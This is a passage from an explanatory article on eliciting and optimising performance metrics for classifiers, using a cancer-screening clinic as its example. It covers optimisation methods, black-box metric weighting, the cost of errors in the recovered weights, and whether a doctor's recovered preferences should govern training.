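| 0.875 | 0.438 | 0.865 | 0.750 to 0.875 |
| 0.813 | 0.406 | 0.864 | 0.813 to 0.875 |

The third classifier is already within 0.0001 of the best possible score.

The Frank–Wolfe method suits smooth convex costs, which include many quadratic metrics. Suppose the doctor whose cost is r₁ + r₂ + 2r₁² + r₂² has a classifier that misses 30% of cancers and flags 10% of healthy people. The slopes of her cost are then 1 + 4·0.3 = 2.2 for misses and 1 + 2·0.1 = 1.2 for false alarms. At a prevalence of 10%, one missed cancer therefore counts 16.5 times as much as one false alarm, so the next classifier flags anyone whose risk is at least 5.7%. The method mixes this classifier with the current one, giving the new one a share of 2/(t + 1) in round t, and recalculates the slopes. The final result is a mixture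 of several classifiers, one of which is drawn at random for each patient.

Absolute gaps between groups produce a convex cost with kinks, where the slope jumps. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two other methods for such costs. To come within ε of the best score, apart from estimation errors, the number of linear problems grows as follows, where d is the number of confusion-matrix entries:

| Metric | Method | Linear problems to solve |
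|---|---|---|
| Linear | Lowest expected cost | 1 |
| Linear-fractional | Bisection | log(1/ε) |
| Convex and smooth | Frank–Wolfe | 1/ε |
| Convex with kinks | Gradient descent–ascent | 1/ε² |
| Convex with kinks | Ellipsoid | d²·log(d/ε) |

These rounds cost computing time but no further answers from the doctor.

### When nobody has a formula

Sometimes a computer can evaluate a metric that the builder cannot write down. For example, an outside body might score a classifier's fairness without revealing anyone's sex. *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Iterative Example Weighting* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) describes how to train classifiers for such metrics. They assume a large training sample, which may contain wrong labels or come from a different population, and a small, reliable validation sample on which they can obtain the metric's value.

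The method looks for weights on the training cases that reproduce the metric's values on the validation sample. Suppose the hidden metric is 9·TP + TN and 10% of the validation sample have cancer. Flagging everybody scores 0.9, and so does flagging nobody. If the training data come from a hospital where half the patients had cancer, the weights w₁ on sick cases and w₀ on healthy ones must satisfy

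0.5·w₁ = 0.9 and 0.5·w₀ = 0.9.

Both weights are 1.8, so the clinic should flag anyone the hospital's model gives a risk of at least 50%. If sick people look the same in both samples, and so do healthy people, a 50% risk in the hospital corresponds to 10% in the screening population. Two scores were enough for the method to find the right cut-off without the formula, because each score is a number and not just a preference.

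If label errors are more common in some groups of cases than in others, the weights can vary by group, which requires one score per class and group. For nonlinear metrics, the method scores small variations of the current classifier to estimate the metric's local slopes, then uses these in a Frank–Wolfe search. The method adjusts the outputs of an existing probability model without retraining it.

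In one experiment, the task was to predict which people in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000. The hidden metric was the geometric mean of four rates, the true-positive and true-negative rates for men and for women. Over five random splits of the data, the method averaged 0.822 on this metric, compared with 0.736 for a model trained for accuracy. Most of this improvement came from the much simpler step of tuning a single threshold by querying the metric, which raised the score to 0.812.

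A doctor cannot report that a classifier is worth 0.9, so she cannot use this procedure directly. Hiranandani's thesis considers replacing the scores with comparisons, but each round would then need at least several answers to find the local slopes. The method also works with known metrics, so a clinic that has already recovered a formula can use it to correct for faulty training labels.

### What an error in the weights costs

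Let m be the doctor's true weights and m̂ the recovered ones. Training on m̂ produces a confusion matrix Ĉ, while her best matrix is C*. Since Ĉ is the best matrix under m̂, it scores at least as well as C* there, and therefore

m·C* − m·Ĉ ≤ (m − m̂)·(C* − Ĉ).

The loss is at most the size of the error in the weights times the distance between the two matrices. If the edge of the feasible set is smooth, that distance also shrinks as the error shrinks, so halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

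The table shows the effect on the artificial population, where 500 of 1,000 people are sick, for a doctor whose true ratio is nine:

| Ratio used in training | Threshold | Cancers found | False alarms | Loss, in missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 490 | 230 | 0 |
| 8.1 | 11% | 489 | 220 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 20% | 478 | 160 | 4.1 |
| 2.3 | 30% | 465 | 119 | 13 |
| 1 (accuracy) | 50% | 431 | 69 | 41 |

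A classifier trained with the estimate of 8.1 from the worked search is almost as good as one trained on the true metric. The estimate of 2.3, which resulted from one mistake in the first round, gives a classifier that is worse by the equivalent of 13 missed cancers, but still much better than one trained for accuracy.

In the earlier example with a ratio of four, a model assigned a 20% risk to people whose real risk was 10%. As long as the clinic keeps that model, the error in the ratio and the error in the scores cancel, because a threshold of 20% on the scores flags people from a real risk of 10%. The clinic loses performance when it replaces that model with a well-calibrated one and still uses the ratio of four.

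Good weights also cannot make up for poor estimates of the class probabilities. For concave metrics with a known formula, Hiranandani and colleagues bound the loss from their example-weighting method by a sum of terms, including one proportional to the error in the weights and another proportional to the average error in the estimated probabilities.

### Should the clinic optimise the recovered metric?

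The case for training on the recovered metric rests on four premises:

1. The doctor's preference between classifiers depends only on their confusion matrices.
2. Her metric belongs to the family that the method assumes.
3. Her metric holds beyond the population on which the clinic elicited it.
4. Her preference is the one that should govern.

If all four are true, the classifier with the highest recovered score is the one the clinic should use, apart from estimation error.

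One objection to the first premise is that a confusion matrix counts errors but does not show who suffers them. Suppose 40 of 100 cancers would never have done harm. One classifier finds all 40 of these and 45 of the 60 dangerous ones, while another finds 25 and 55. If their false alarms are equal, every metric that rewards true positives scores the first higher, because it finds 85 cancers and the second finds 80, but a doctor who knew the details would choose the second. Training makes this problem worse, because a doctor who compares two classifiers may overlook such a difference by accident, but a program that searches for the highest score will systematically favour detecting the harmless cancers if they are easier to detect.

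*Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) notes that every measure that reduces a confusion matrix to one number must give some different matrices the same value, so any single score discards information. In metric elicitation, the doctor's trade-off determines which matrices get the same score, but she can't control which classifiers have the same matrix.

A defender can reply that the clinic may add whatever is missing, for example by making dangerous and harmless cancers separate classes, or by including running costs and waiting times as Bhateja and colleagues do. This works for any consideration that somebody has thought of and can measure. But separating the cancers would require more comparisons. It would also require labels that may not exist, since doctors often can't tell whether a cancer they removed would have become dangerous. The premise is therefore more plausible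 for choosing between similar versions of one model than for searching over all classifiers.

The second premise is easier to check, because the clinic can hold back some comparisons with real trade-offs and see whether the recovered metric predicts the answers. Small departures from the assumed family matter little if the metric is accurate for the classifiers that the clinic might use.

The third premise goes further than the method's own motivation, since Hiranandani and colleagues want to recover the trade-offs a user has "given the task, context, and population at hand". In the screening example, at a prevalence of 1%, classifier A finds eight cancers with 99 false alarms, about 12 per cancer. With a ratio of nine, screening nobody is better than using A. A doctor who was happy with A in the old population may reject this, perhaps because a test that finds 80% of cancers still seems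 good to her. In that case she may be weighing percentages rather than the number of people affected.

One reply is that her ratio should stay the same, because a missed cancer is as bad for the patient, and an unnecessary test as unpleasant, whether the disease is common or rare. This is a good argument if each error has the same consequences in both populations, but the consequences may differ, for example if younger patients lose more years of life or extra recalls lengthen the waiting list for everyone. Even if the argument holds, the search recovers her actual preferences, which may differ from the ones she should have.

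The clinic can check whether the old estimate still holds by asking her to make two comparisons in the new population. Her choice between A and screening nobody shows whether her ratio is above or below about 12, and a second pair could do the same for a ratio of seven. If her answers place her ratio between the two, the old estimate is probably good enough. Otherwise the clinic should repeat the search, which takes only a few more answers.

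Comparisons made by one doctor can't establish the fourth premise, however many there are, because patients or other doctors may have different ratios. But training a classifier for each ratio shows which patients the disagreement affects. If the doctor's ratio is nine and a patient group's is 50, the two classifiers differ only on patients whose risk is between about 2% and 10%.
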